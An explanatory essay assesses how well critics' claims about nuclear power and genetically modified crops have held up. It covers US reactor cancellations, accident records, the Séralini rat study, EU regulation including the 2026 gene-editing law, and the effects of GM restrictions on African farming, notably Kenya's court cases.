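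### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

US reactor orders began to collapse years before the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause …?*, found that about 40 per cent of all US reactor cancellations came before 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy 1945-1985* counts 40 cancelled orders in the four years before Three Mile Island and another 61 between the accident and the mid-1980s.

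Slower growth in demand for electricity was probably the main reason. Demand grew by about 7 per cent a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, then by about 3 per cent a year after the oil shocks. If a reactor takes ten years to build, demand doubles in that time at 7 per cent growth but rises by only about a third at 3 per cent. Utilities usually keep 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at the busiest hour. By 1975 they had 35 per cent more, and the surplus remained above 30 per cent until at least 1984.

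Official forecasts had been even less accurate. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission expected the United States to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 could have generated all the electricity Americans used that year.

Borrowing also became very expensive, as interest rates peaked at around 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981. A 1978 law opened the market to independent power producers, so utilities could buy electricity without building new plants.

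Government reviews from the time support this account but don't rule out that opponents contributed. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by Congress's auditors at GAO, puts slower growth in demand first among five causes, followed by trouble raising money. The other three are slow regulation, doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power, and construction problems. In 1984, two years before Chernobyl, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described nuclear power as an option that no electric utility would seriously consider. By 1989, GAO was citing both higher costs and strong public opposition as reasons not to order a plant.

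Outside critics deserve some of the blame or credit for the reactors that the United States did not build. They helped raise costs through the licensing system and helped turn the public against the industry. But utilities would have cancelled many reactors anyway.

The cancellations may still have done harm. A finished reactor has cheaper fuel than a coal plant and would normally run first, so extra reactors would have reduced coal burning even with surplus capacity. Blaming critics for the resulting pollution requires showing that a particular plant would have opened without them. That is plausible for the finished plant at Shoreham, but much less so for a reactor that a utility ordered in 1974 and never needed.

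More recent losses have also had other causes. *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) points out that US regulators licensed 14 reactors during a revival of interest in the 2000s, but companies built only two. Cheap gas from fracking undercut the rest, and electricity demand stopped growing after the 2008 financial crisis. Even France, whose government supported nuclear power, had little reason to keep building by 1988, when its existing reactors were running at only 61 per cent of capacity. Physics Today lists low gas prices and weak demand among the reasons existing US reactors closed. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shut in 2019, with 15 years left on its licence.

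### The accident record

Critics of nuclear power made many predictions, and the accident record supports some of them. US intervenors argued that emergency cooling might fail, and licensing boards set the objection aside. Koomey and Hultman recall that the industry had assured the public that an accident like Three Mile Island could not happen.

Serious accidents may also have been more frequent than the industry's calculations implied. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that the core of an older US reactor has a 1 in 20,000 chance of damage each year. The world had more than 360 reactors in 1985 and has about 440 now, so reactors have probably run for a combined total of very roughly 20,000 years. At the estimated rate, we would expect about one accident with a melted core in that time. There have been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The difference could be bad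 luck, and Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that US utilities never used, so this only modestly supports the critics.

People who warned that an accident could devastate a region were right. Chernobyl contaminated 3,110 square kilometres so heavily that people had to leave, and the clean-up required more than 500,000 workers. Estimates of Fukushima's cost over 40 years start at about $330 billion.

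Nuclear power appears to have killed fewer people than coal for each unit of electricity, even with the projected deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima included. This is evidence against the expectation that it would kill more people than the alternatives. Scientific American reports an estimate that Chernobyl's radiation will cause tens of thousands of cancers across Europe over 80 years, an increase mostly too small to detect among the cancers that would have occurred anyway. The exception is thyroid cancer, which had visible epidemics in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, although only 1 to 2 per cent of those cases were fatal.

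The projected number of cancers may be too high. WePlanet DACH's *What if Chernobyl had been a coal burning power plant* (2026) cautions that projections from tiny doses to very large populations are extremely uncertain. But the deaths attributed to coal are also statistical, and no doctor can identify the estimated 1,100 Germans who died each year because reactors closed. The evidence on air pollution is stronger, because it includes European studies that followed more than 350,000 people exposed to everyday levels of pollution. Still, the inability to name victims is no more reason to dismiss the projected cancers than to dismiss the deaths from coal.

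### Governments and opponents today

Several governments that turned away from nuclear power after Chernobyl have since reconsidered. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Italy the most direct case, because a 1987 referendum led the country to close its plants and prohibit new ones. In 2025 the Italian cabinet approved a draft law to allow nuclear power again, and the Belgian parliament repealed its phase-out law. Reversal is easiest where reactors are still running, whereas Italy would have to build new ones at today's prices.

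Some opponents now put more weight on cost and speed than on accidents. Skryhan (2026), who works with the environmental organisation Green Network, marked the 40th anniversary of Chernobyl by questioning in *Nuclear Renaissance or Nuclear Mirage* whether nuclear power can be built quickly and cheaply enough to help with climate change. The recent cost overruns at Vogtle lend this argument some support. But it is an argument against ordering new reactors, and gives little reason to close one that already costs only $10 a megawatt-hour to run.

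## What campaigners said about genetically modified crops and what Europe did

Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops, like those against nuclear power, made several claims, some of which have held up much better than others. Breeders create a GM crop by changing a plant's DNA in the laboratory, usually by inserting a gene from another species. Only two traits are common. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, typically glyphosate, which the US company Monsanto sold as Roundup, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and make a protein that kills certain insects that eat the plant. In 2015 farmers grew crops with one or both traits on about 12 per cent of the world's cropland, but on very little of Europe's.

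From the late 1990s, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and organic farmers argued that GM food might make people ill, that the crops would harm wildlife and increase herbicide use, and that a few companies would come to control seed. The health claim has not held up for the crops sold so far. The claims about wildlife and herbicides were partly right. The argument over seed is mostly about who should own it, which safety trials cannot settle. The broadest review of these claims is the US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), whose committee of 20 heard 80 speakers and read more than 700 documents and comments from the public.

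### Whether GM food makes people ill

In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The potatoes were experimental, were not on sale, and contained a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that protects the plant against pests. Pusztai and a colleague, Stanley Ewen, fed rats the GM potatoes, ordinary potatoes, or ordinary potatoes with the lectin mixed in. Six rats ate each diet for ten days.

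Mixing in the lectin was a sensible control, because it could separate the effect of the protein from the effect of genetic engineering. According to *Science, safety, and trust*, the stomach lining was thicker in rats that ate the lectin, whether it was engineered into the potatoes or mixed in, but only the GM potatoes made tissue grow in part of the small intestine. Pusztai and Ewen suspected that inserting the gene had caused this growth, which, if true, would cast doubt on every GM crop.

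The experiment was much too weak to show that. Its groups of six were very small, and the GM potatoes also differed from the ordinary ones in nutrients, which could have affected the gut. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, reviewed the work in 1999 and advised against drawing any conclusion from it. The institute had suspended Pusztai and barred him from speaking publicly, which did not reassure people who already suspected a cover-up.

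The most famous alarm came in September 2012 from Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen in France. His team studied 200 rats for two years, which *A Closer Look at GE Corn Findings* (Nicole, 2012) equates to about 65 years of human life. The team divided the rats into single-sex groups of ten. Some groups ate diets with one of three levels of NK603, a Monsanto maize that tolerates glyphosate, grown with or without Roundup. Others drank water containing Roundup. Only one group of each sex received neither the maize nor Roundup. The team reported earlier deaths, large breast tumours, and liver and kidney damage in the treated rats.

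Photographs of the tumours spread worldwide. Séralini's team had made journalists sign an agreement not to contact anyone else about the paper before publication, so the first news stories could not include independent criticism.

The main weakness was the small number of rats. OECD guidelines recommend at least 20 animals of each sex per group for a long toxicity study and at least 50 for a cancer study. The strain, Sprague-Dawley, also develops many tumours without any treatment. Food Safety News' *Controversial Seralini GMO study retracted from journal* (2013) cites the biologist PZ Myers, who put the natural rate at up to 70 per cent of males and 87 per cent of females.

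The deaths show that groups of ten are too small to establish much. Two of the ten untreated females died before the control group's average lifespan, compared with seven of ten in the worst-affected group on GM maize. If the diet had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. Six groups of females ate GM maize, so one such result among them would not be surprising.

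EFSA's *Séralini et al. study conclusions not supported by data* reports that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and six member states each assessed the Séralini paper and found serious defects in its design and methods. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. According to Scientific American's *Study Linking Genetically Modified Corn to Rat Tumors Is Retracted*, the publisher said it had found no evidence of fraud, but that "no definitive conclusions can be reached". Another journal republished the paper in June 2014.

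Séralini's group protested in *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment* that the editor had known about the study's supposed weaknesses when he accepted it. This is a fair complaint about the retraction, since journals rarely withdraw papers merely for being inconclusive. However, the *Republished study* still concluded that the maize and the herbicide had caused disease, which the data could not show.

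The group's criticism of industry's own tests was better supported. Monsanto had also used about ten rats of each sex per group, and for only 90 days. Young rats have few tumours, so small groups are less of a problem in a short study, but such a study can still miss real harm. The National Academies calculated that a change in white blood cell count had to be about 25 to 35 per cent for one typical study to detect it reliably. In another study, researchers engineered rice to make a toxic kidney-bean lectin and found no meaningful effect on rats after 90 days. The rice may have been harmless, or the test may have been too insensitive to detect the harm. *Strategic science translation in emerging science* reports that the researcher Marek Cuhra found a further problem in studies of glyphosate-tolerant soya, where many of the crops fed to the animals had never been sprayed with glyphosate.

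Better evidence on NK603 came in 2019, when Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues published *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*. With European Union (EU) funding, they fed the maize to a different strain of rat for up to two years and found no harm. This is much better evidence against the claim about the maize than against the claim about Roundup in drinking water. Expert bodies still disagree about glyphosate. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called it probably carcinogenic in 2015, and EFSA then judged it unlikely to cause cancer in people.

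As well as reviewing rat studies, the National Academies committee compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where people ate little of it. It found no pattern in cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism or food allergies that suggested harm from GM food. Records of US livestock from 1983 to 2011 showed no decline in health as farmers switched to GM feed. These comparisons could miss a small effect, and most farm animals die young, but a large effect would probably have shown up. The committee concluded that the GM foods on sale posed no greater risk to health than their conventional equivalents, and added that any new food might have subtle effects that nobody detects.

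The campaign group Food & Water Watch accused the National Academies of taking money from biotechnology firms and relying on "pro-GMO scientists". HealthDay's *Genetically Modified Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds* (2016) lists the funders of the National Academies' report on genetically modified crops as three charitable funds, the US Department of Agriculture and the academy.

A future GM crop could still be dangerous. In the 1990s a seed company abandoned a soybean containing a Brazil nut protein after tests showed that people allergic to the nuts would react to it. Campaigners were right to demand that each crop be tested. But they were wrong to treat genetic modification itself as the danger, since conventional breeding can also raise the level of natural poisons in a plant. Sweden banned a conventionally bred potato variety for that reason in the 1980s.

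### Butterflies and other wildlife

In 1999 the entomologist John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University dusted milkweed leaves with pollen from Bt maize and put monarch caterpillars on them. The caterpillars eat only milkweed, which often grows in and around maize fields. After four days, 11 of the 25 caterpillars had died. None died on leaves with ordinary pollen or no pollen.

The experiment showed that Bt pollen could kill monarchs, but not how great the risk was in the wild. Losey's team had matched the amount of pollen to real leaves only by eye, and nobody knew how often wild caterpillars would eat that much. Government and university scientists spent the next two years finding out. In papers published together in 2001, they concluded that pollen from the main Bt varieties had a negligible effect on monarch populations. One little-planted variety did have pollen toxic enough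 to matter, and its makers withdrew it. The National Academies recommend this follow-up as a model for resolving disputes about food safety. Losey's study was a reasonable warning, but campaigners raised a false alarm by presenting it as proof that GM maize was wiping out the butterfly.

Herbicide-tolerant crops may be a greater threat to monarchs, because glyphosate kills milkweed. By 2016 studies had not shown that the loss of milkweed caused the monarch's decline, but researchers had not agreed that glyphosate played no part.

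British trials give campaigners clearer support. Researchers compared GM herbicide-tolerant beet, oilseed rape and maize with ordinary varieties in about 200 fields, and reported in 2003 that the GM beet and rape fields had fewer weeds, fewer weed seeds and fewer of some insects, including butterflies. The GM maize fields had more weeds than the ordinary ones, partly because farmers were treating ordinary maize with a harsher herbicide that the EU later withdrew. The damage came from how well each spray killed weeds, not from the engineered gene. Greenpeace activists had cut down one of the trial fields in 1999, destroying some of the evidence for one of the movement's better arguments.

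The National Academies found that farmers sprayed less insecticide on insect-resistant (Bt) maize and cotton, and that Bt fields tended to have more kinds of insects than fields of ordinary varieties sprayed with insecticide.

### Herbicides and resistant weeds

Campaigners predicted that herbicide-tolerant crops would commit farmers to spraying more and more herbicide. Herbicide use per hectare fell when farmers first adopted the crops, but the decline generally did not last. The National Academies consider the total weight of herbicide a poor measure of harm, because a kilogram of one product can be far more toxic than a kilogram of another.

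The prediction about weeds was right. Farmers who spray the same herbicide every year kill the susceptible weeds and leave the resistant ones to multiply, and in many places weeds can now survive glyphosate. Insects have adapted too where farmers ignored precautions. In India, for example, a cotton pest called the pink bollworm is widely resistant to two Bt proteins. In the United States, regulators required farmers to plant some non-Bt crops nearby, so that susceptible insects would survive and breed with the rare resistant ones. Resistance developed slowly where farmers complied.

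Herbicide resistance in weeds is a reason to regulate how farmers use genetically modified crops, but a weak reason to ban them all, since weeds also evolve resistance on conventional farms.

### Who owns the seed

Companies patent GM varieties and can charge for their use or forbid farmers to replant saved seed. A National Academies committee confirmed parts of the campaigners' complaint. The supply of non-GM varieties shrank in the United States and Brazil as GM crops spread, and wealthy institutions can use patents to keep out small farmers and plant breeders. But companies also patent conventional varieties, and the committee wanted more research on whether concentration among seed companies was raising prices. Most farmers who adopted GM crops gained financially, though results varied widely.

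Strict safety rules can increase corporate concentration. A single 90-day rat study costs about €250,000, which a multinational can afford more easily than a university or a small breeder. Campaigners who wanted both heavier testing and less corporate control seldom acknowledged that these goals could conflict.

Some people also object because they think moving genes between species is wrong, while others want to know how their food was made or to protect organic farming. These objections were never about measurable harm. Peter Melchett, then head of Greenpeace UK, told a House of Lords committee in 1998 that the organisation's opposition was "permanent and definite and complete", because major uncertainties would always remain. People are entitled to that position, but presenting it as a response to particular studies is misleading, because no study could change it.

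### Converts and remaining critics

Some campaigners changed their minds. Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer who had helped destroy GM trial plots in the 1990s, publicly apologised in January 2013. He said he had defended the scientific consensus on climate change while rejecting it on GM crops. Stephen Tindale, a former director of Greenpeace UK, also came to support the technology. These changes of mind show that the evidence could persuade committed opponents, though neither the men's earlier opposition nor their later support is evidence about whether the food is safe.

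Some scientists still object. The European Network of Scientists for Social and Environmental Responsibility called the retraction of Séralini's paper "a travesty of science". In 2015 Angelika Hilbeck and colleagues published a statement, with about 300 signatories, that there was no scientific consensus on GM safety. Their criticism of the rigour of many tests is fair, and the National Academies also made it. But their case depends mainly on gaps in the research, not on a reliable finding that any GM food on the market has harmed people.

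### From moratorium to national bans

GM soya reached Europe in late 1996, months after the British government admitted that eating beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" had probably killed people. As a result, people had little trust in official assurances about food. Exporters also mixed GM soya with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not avoid it.

The EU stopped approving new GM crops after 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Some governments also banned crops that the EU had already approved. The EU adopted a stricter approval law in 2001 and the labelling and tracing rules in 2003, and approvals resumed in 2004.

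The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had caused undue delay, including on 24 of the 27 products in dispute, and that six EU countries had imposed bans without an adequate risk assessment. The EU's own scientific committees had reviewed the evidence for those bans and found no reason to change their favourable opinions. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale.

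Pressure for more testing continued. In 2013, the year after Séralini's paper, the European Commission began requiring 90-day rat studies of whole GM foods. The National Academies infer that the Commission was responding to citizens' concerns as well as expert judgement.

A 2015 directive allowed member states to ban the cultivation of an approved GM crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, as long as these did not conflict with EFSA's safety assessment. Seventeen countries and parts of two others, including Scotland and Wales, opted out of growing GM maize. Governments could be more honest than under the earlier bans, because they no longer had to present a political choice as a safety finding. European farmers kept importing large amounts of GM soya for their animals, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the crops were too dangerous to eat.

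Europe's losses from restricting GM crops are hard to estimate. US yields of maize, soya and cotton did not rise noticeably faster after farmers adopted GM varieties, so European shoppers probably gave up little. But farmers with serious insect problems lost a way to spray less insecticide, and companies had little reason to develop other traits for Europe. The restrictions may have done more harm in Africa, where some governments followed Europe's example.

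### The relaxation of 2026

Newer techniques, above all CRISPR gene editing, can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne brought a case over such plants, and in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GM law covered them. Older varieties that breeders had created by irradiating seeds remained exempt, even though radiation causes random mutations throughout the plant's DNA. Laboratories often cannot tell an edited plant from a conventional one, and a Commission study concluded in 2021 that the law no longer suited the technology.

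On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), which divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, within limits on the size and number of changes. Once officials verify that a plant qualifies, the law will treat it like any other crop. All other edited plants fall into category 2 and remain under the GM rules, with some modifications. The *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the British agriculture ministry, compares the treatment of category 1 to England's 2025 rules.

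The relaxation does not cover crops with genes from unrelated species, which stay under the old law. These include nearly all the crops that campaigners fought over in the 1990s. Edited plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot enter category 1 either. The regulation cites resistant weeds and increased spraying as reasons for excluding herbicide tolerance, so one of the campaigners' better-supported claims is now part of EU law. It excludes insecticidal plants because they may harm pollinators, which is harder to reconcile with the evidence that Bt crops reduced spraying.

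Campaigners lost on patents. Osborne Clarke's *EU approves lighter-touch regulation of gene editing in plants* (2026) reports that last-minute amendments to restrict patents failed. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) reports that companies may patent edited plants but not traits that occur in nature, and that farmers keep the right to save and replant seed.

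The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain under the GM rules while the European Commission works out the detailed procedures. *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, an article on the campaign site GMWatch, reports two legal challenges to the regulation, one by Slovakia in the Court of Justice and one by the German organic breeder Dottenfelder Bio-Saat and others in the EU's General Court.

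Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, justified the lawsuit with fears that modified food might harm people's health, as Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026) reports. The evidence gives little support to that fear, especially for plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. The Austrian organic farmers' association BIO AUSTRIA (2026) has a stronger objection. It supports the case partly because it thinks the new law restricts freedom of choice. Shoppers can avoid category 1 plants by buying organic food, because organic farmers are not allowed to use them, but the GM labelling rules will no longer help shoppers avoid them in other food.

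## How European restrictions affected farming in Africa

Most African countries grow no GM crops, and some researchers blame Europe. The American political scientist Robert Paarlberg makes the best-known case in *Starved for Science* (2008). He argues that rich countries fed themselves well through agricultural science, then turned against it and spread their opposition to Africa, which still needed the science. Nearly two-thirds of Africans worked in agriculture at the time, and they produced roughly 20 per cent less per person than in 1970.

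European opposition to GM crops could have affected African farming in several ways. African governments may have feared losing European customers, refused food aid that contained GM grain, or adopted strict laws drafted with European money. Campaign groups with European links may also have influenced ministers and judges. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### Fear of losing exports

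African ministers had some reason to worry about trade. European Union countries stopped buying bulk maize from the United States in 1998, which cost American exporters $250 million a year. A private importer once turned away Namibian beef because the cattle had eaten GM maize from South Africa.

Both examples come from *Are genetically modified (GM) crops a commercial risk for Africa?* (Paarlberg, 2006), which found that the risk was small. Paarlberg used 2003 trade figures for 16 African countries to list every export that a nervous buyer might suspect of being GM. The deliberately long list included not only maize and soya but also live animals, meat, milk and honey, since animals might have eaten GM feed and bees might have visited GM flowers. Paarlberg then calculated how much of this trade went to Europe, Asia or the Arab world, where buyers were most likely to object.

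| Country | All farm exports | "Possibly GM" exports | Share of these going to sensitive markets | Sales at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | $938 million | $80 million | 96% | $77 million |
| Sudan | $389 million | $146 million | 100% | $146 million |
| Zimbabwe | $721 million | $68 million | 13% | $9 million |
| Kenya | $1,291 million | $15 million | 16% | $2.4 million |
| Zambia | $119 million | $5 million | 4% | $0.2 million |
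| Namibia | $226 million | $88 million | 0% | None |

Kenya would have lost about 0.2 per cent of its farm exports if it had planted GM crops and every sensitive market had then refused every suspect product. Africa's main exports to Europe were crops such as coffee, tea and cocoa, which nobody sold in GM form. Only Egypt had a serious reason for concern, mainly because of its potatoes and dairy products. Sudan's figure is misleading because it comes almost entirely from exports of live sheep and camels, which were unlikely to have eaten maize or soya.

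The calculation shows no suspect exports from Namibia to Europe, even though an importer had turned away Namibian beef, so the trade records may have missed some shipments. Figures for one year also leave out markets that a country hoped to enter. But even if Kenya's exposure had been ten times as large, it would have been only 2 per cent of the country's farm exports.

African governments had more reason to fear one another's restrictions than Europe's. In nine of the 16 countries, at least 80 per cent of the suspect exports went to other non-Arab African countries. One country's ban therefore gave its neighbours a reason to avoid GM crops too, and European attitudes may have had an indirect effect through such bans. African governments could have removed that risk by agreeing common rules, and in November 2002 ministers from eastern and southern Africa said they would work towards them.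 South Africa had been planting GM crops since 1997 and still sold large amounts of fruit and wine to Europe.

### Zambia's refusal of food aid

A drought in 2001 and 2002 put 15 million people in southern Africa at risk of hunger. The United States offered maize that was partly GM, but Zambia refused it, and its president, Levy Mwanawasa, called it poison. Other governments accepted the maize on the condition that it was milled first.

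The demand for milling made some sense because farmers can plant whole kernels but not flour. Paarlberg attributes the demand partly to a fear that GM maize would spread into local fields and hurt exports to Europe. Zambia also rejected milled maize, so trade cannot have been its only concern.

Zambia's health fears had little scientific support, since Americans had been eating the same maize for years. But the EU was refusing to approve new GM crops at the time, so a Zambian minister could fairly ask why Africans should eat what Europeans would not. Europe's caution was still a poor guide for Zambia. European shoppers who avoided GM maize could buy something else at little extra cost, but a hungry family that did so might go without food, so refusing the maize in Zambia required much stronger evidence of harm.

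Nobody has established how many Zambians, if any, died because of the refusal. The World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, brought in other supplies. The case is good evidence that European doubts influenced an African government, but weak evidence that they caused mass deaths.

### Laws written with European help

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000, lets a country refuse living GM organisms. European governments strongly supported it, and European aid helped African officials prepare laws in line with it. Germany, for example, paid for biosafety work at the African Union, which had drawn up a strict model law.

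The lack of a biosafety law could stop research on GM crops altogether. In 2000 Uganda's agricultural research organisation applied to test insect-resistant cotton and maize, and the national science council refused, partly because the country had no biosafety policy. *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Wesseler, Smart and colleagues, 2017) adds that governments took the treaty to mean they needed a law before they could approve any GM crop. The treaty allows exceptions, and the paper argues that politicians often used the drafting of a law as a way to delay.

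However, for grain imported as food, the treaty only requires the exporter to declare that a shipment may contain GM organisms and is not for planting. Governments that banned GM grain or required it to be milled chose to go further. A biosafety law can also help GM crops reach farmers, because it gives officials a procedure for approving them. Nigeria passed its law in 2015 and approved a GM cowpea in 2019.

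### Kenya's ban and the court cases

Kenya's ban on GM crops and food is the most direct link between a European alarm and an African restriction. The cabinet imposed it on 8 November 2012, when Kenya already had a biosafety law, a regulator and four sets of detailed rules. The health minister, Beth Mugo, cited a study that Séralini's team in France had published less than two months earlier, which included photographs of rats with tumours.

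Kenya meant the ban to last only until experts had reviewed the long-term effects on health. A government taskforce reported in 2014, but the government never published its findings, as Kenya's Court of Appeal noted in *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025). By then the journal had retracted Séralini's paper, but the ban outlasted the retraction by almost nine years. The paper helps explain why Kenya imposed the ban, but Kenyan ministers were responsible for keeping it so long.

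President William Ruto's cabinet lifted the ban on 3 October 2022, during a drought, and opponents filed at least four petitions against the decision. That December the High Court ordered the government to wait, citing the precautionary principle. In October 2023 the Environment and Land Court decided a challenge from the Law Society of Kenya, finding that the country had adequate rules for GM crops (Kenya Law, 2023). In November 2024 the High Court struck out the other petitions, ruling that the Environment and Land Court had already settled the matter.

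The Kenya Peasants League, a farmers' group, appealed, and on 7 March 2025 the Court of Appeal barred the government from taking further steps to allow GM imports or carry out the 2022 decision. The judges reasoned that GM crops are very hard to withdraw once farmers have adopted them, and that waiting "a couple of months" for a full hearing would do little harm. They did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the cabinet had acted lawfully.

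The first point is a good reason for caution about planting but a much weaker reason to stop imports, because grain that goes straight to a mill does not breed with other plants. The second point looks weaker in hindsight, since GM maize imports were still blocked 18 months later, when another drought had ruined the harvest. Sihlobo (2026), in *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports*, warned that Kenya might have to import about two million tonnes, half its annual needs. Kenyans eat white maize, which few countries export. South Africa had just harvested a record 17.4 million tonnes of maize and consumes only 12 million, according to allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026), a reprint of the same article.

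Wandile Sihlobo is chief economist of South Africa's agricultural business chamber, whose members would gain from selling maize to Kenya, but the shortage is real. The ban costs Kenya whatever extra it pays for non-GM maize from elsewhere, and it harms people who cannot afford the higher price. Nobody appears to have calculated the extra cost or the harm.

In a separate case about planting, the High Court in Kisumu is considering a challenge to the approval of MON 89034, an insect-resistant maize. In March 2024 it barred further approvals while the case is pending. The biosafety authority told the court that several agencies review every GM crop before release, according to Eastleigh Voice's *Court hears final arguments in GMO maize case*. The judge asked for written submissions by July 2026 before preparing a judgment. That month the authority told border officials that all GM imports need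 its clearance, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

Campaign groups have clearly been effective in these cases, but the campaigns did not come only from Europe. Greenpeace Africa, part of an international organisation based in Amsterdam, celebrated the 2025 ruling alongside the Kenya Peasants League and the Biodiversity and Biosafety Association of Kenya. But Kenyan groups and lawyers brought the petitions, and many of their arguments were about public consultation and the ownership of seed. Leny (2026) reports in *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* that the association's coordinator, Ann Maina, described the dispute as a struggle against corporate control. In November 2025 another Kenyan court struck down parts of a seed law that had restricted farmers from saving and sharing indigenous seeds, a complaint that does not depend on Séralini's rat study.

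### Other reasons for slow adoption

Seed companies had little to offer most African farmers. They developed their first GM crops for large commercial farms in temperate countries, while many African smallholders grow cassava, sorghum, millet and cowpeas. Paarlberg concedes that few African farmers grew soya, the most successful GM crop, and that those who did might not have been able to afford the seed.

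Early results were promising where a suitable crop existed. Small farmers on South Africa's Makhathini Flats who switched to insect-resistant cotton earned an average of $50 more per hectare each season, according to a 2001 study that Paarlberg cites. But the farmers relied on one company for credit, and when it stopped lending, many gave up cotton.

Weak markets for seed and fertiliser hold back conventional crops too. Kenyan farmers can already buy high-yielding hybrid maize, but Leny reports that yields remain low because soils are poor and farmers use little fertiliser. *Grain legume seed systems for smallholder farmers* describes how a Nigerian breeding programme, running since the early 1970s, produced conventional cowpea varieties that resist several insects, diseases and parasitic weeds. European opposition to GM crops did not prevent the development of either the maize or the cowpeas.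 The publisher's summary of *Starved for Science* describes African farmers who lack improved seeds, fertiliser and irrigation, and GM approval would supply only the seeds.

Burkina Faso gave up GM cotton for commercial reasons. Its farmers began growing Monsanto's insect-resistant cotton in 2008, and within a few years it covered most of the country's cotton land. The plants yielded well and needed less spraying, but their fibres were shorter than those of local varieties, and ginning mills extracted less lint from each tonne. Burkina Faso's cotton companies had built their reputation on long fibres, so they lost money on the crop even though many farmers gained. The companies phased it out by 2016 and sought compensation from Monsanto.

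Some African governments also have their own reasons to refuse GM crops. Tanzanian officials say the country already produces 128 per cent of the food it needs without them, and they want to keep control of its seed supply, according to the Daily News article *GMO rift widens*. This is a weak argument against letting individual farmers choose, but it didn't have to come from Europe. Algeria, Madagascar and Zimbabwe also ban GM crops and imports.

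Other African countries have adopted GM crops. South Africa grows GM maize, soya and cotton on a large scale. Nigerian farmers planted their first insect-resistant cowpeas in June 2021, and the country approved a GM maize in 2024. *Kenya opens the gate for importation and cultivation of Genetically Modified Organisms*, a note by the law firm Adams & Adams, also lists Ethiopia and Malawi among the adopters. In several countries the only GM crop is cotton. The EU's rules were much the same for all of these countries, so differences between African governments must explain much of why some adopted GM crops and others did not.

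### How economists calculate the cost of a delay

Delaying a new crop has a cost, even if Europe caused only part of the delay. Economists estimate this cost by comparing the total gains if farmers get the crop now with the total if they get it later. They first estimate how much more a farmer would harvest with the crop, then how quickly farmers would adopt it. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The extra harvest lowers prices for shoppers and costs for farmers. Economists add up these gains over the years, giving less weight to later ones because money is worth more now than in the future.

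Wesseler and colleagues applied this method to cowpeas that resist the pod borer, a caterpillar. They assumed that the crop would raise yields by 12.5 per cent and that 40 per cent of production would switch to it over 20 years. For Nigeria, they valued the total future gains to farmers and shoppers at about $710 million. They discounted later gains by 4 per cent a year, so a one-year delay costs about 4 per cent of the total, or $28 million, and a ten-year delay costs about a third, or $235 million.

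The researchers also counted reduced stunting, a benefit that most such studies leave out. Stunted children are very short for their age because of poor diet or health, and more food should mean fewer of them. The researchers valued each case at $1,000, which they considered low. Including stunting added $5 million or $19 million to the cost of a year's delay in Nigeria, depending on how they estimated the effect, so they give the total as a range of $33 million to $46 million.

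| Crop and country | Cost of a one-year delay | Cost of a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cowpea, Benin | $2.0–2.4 million | $17–20 million |
| Cowpea, Niger | $14.8–14.9 million | $124–126 million |
| Cowpea, Nigeria | $33.1–46.6 million | $279–392 million |
| Maize, Kenya | $21.9–49.8 million | $184–419 million |
| Cooking banana, Uganda | $57.0–97.4 million | $479–819 million |

Wesseler and colleagues also estimated that delaying the cowpea by a year would cause between 100 and 3,000 deaths in Nigeria. The range comes from running the model with different assumptions about how many farmers adopt the crop, how fast they do so and how food affects malnutrition. Nobody knows which combination is right, so the midpoint isn't necessarily the best estimate. Unlike a statistical margin of error, the range also doesn't indicate how likely it is to contain the true number, which could lie outside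 it.

Some of the assumptions look generous. The nutrition estimate assumes Nigerians would eat 25 per cent more cowpeas, although the crop was supposed to raise yields by only half that much. One of its two versions also assumes that 1 per cent more calories would mean 1 per cent less stunting. But the researchers counted only the energy in cowpeas, not the protein, which children need, and they left out the health benefits of spraying less insecticide.

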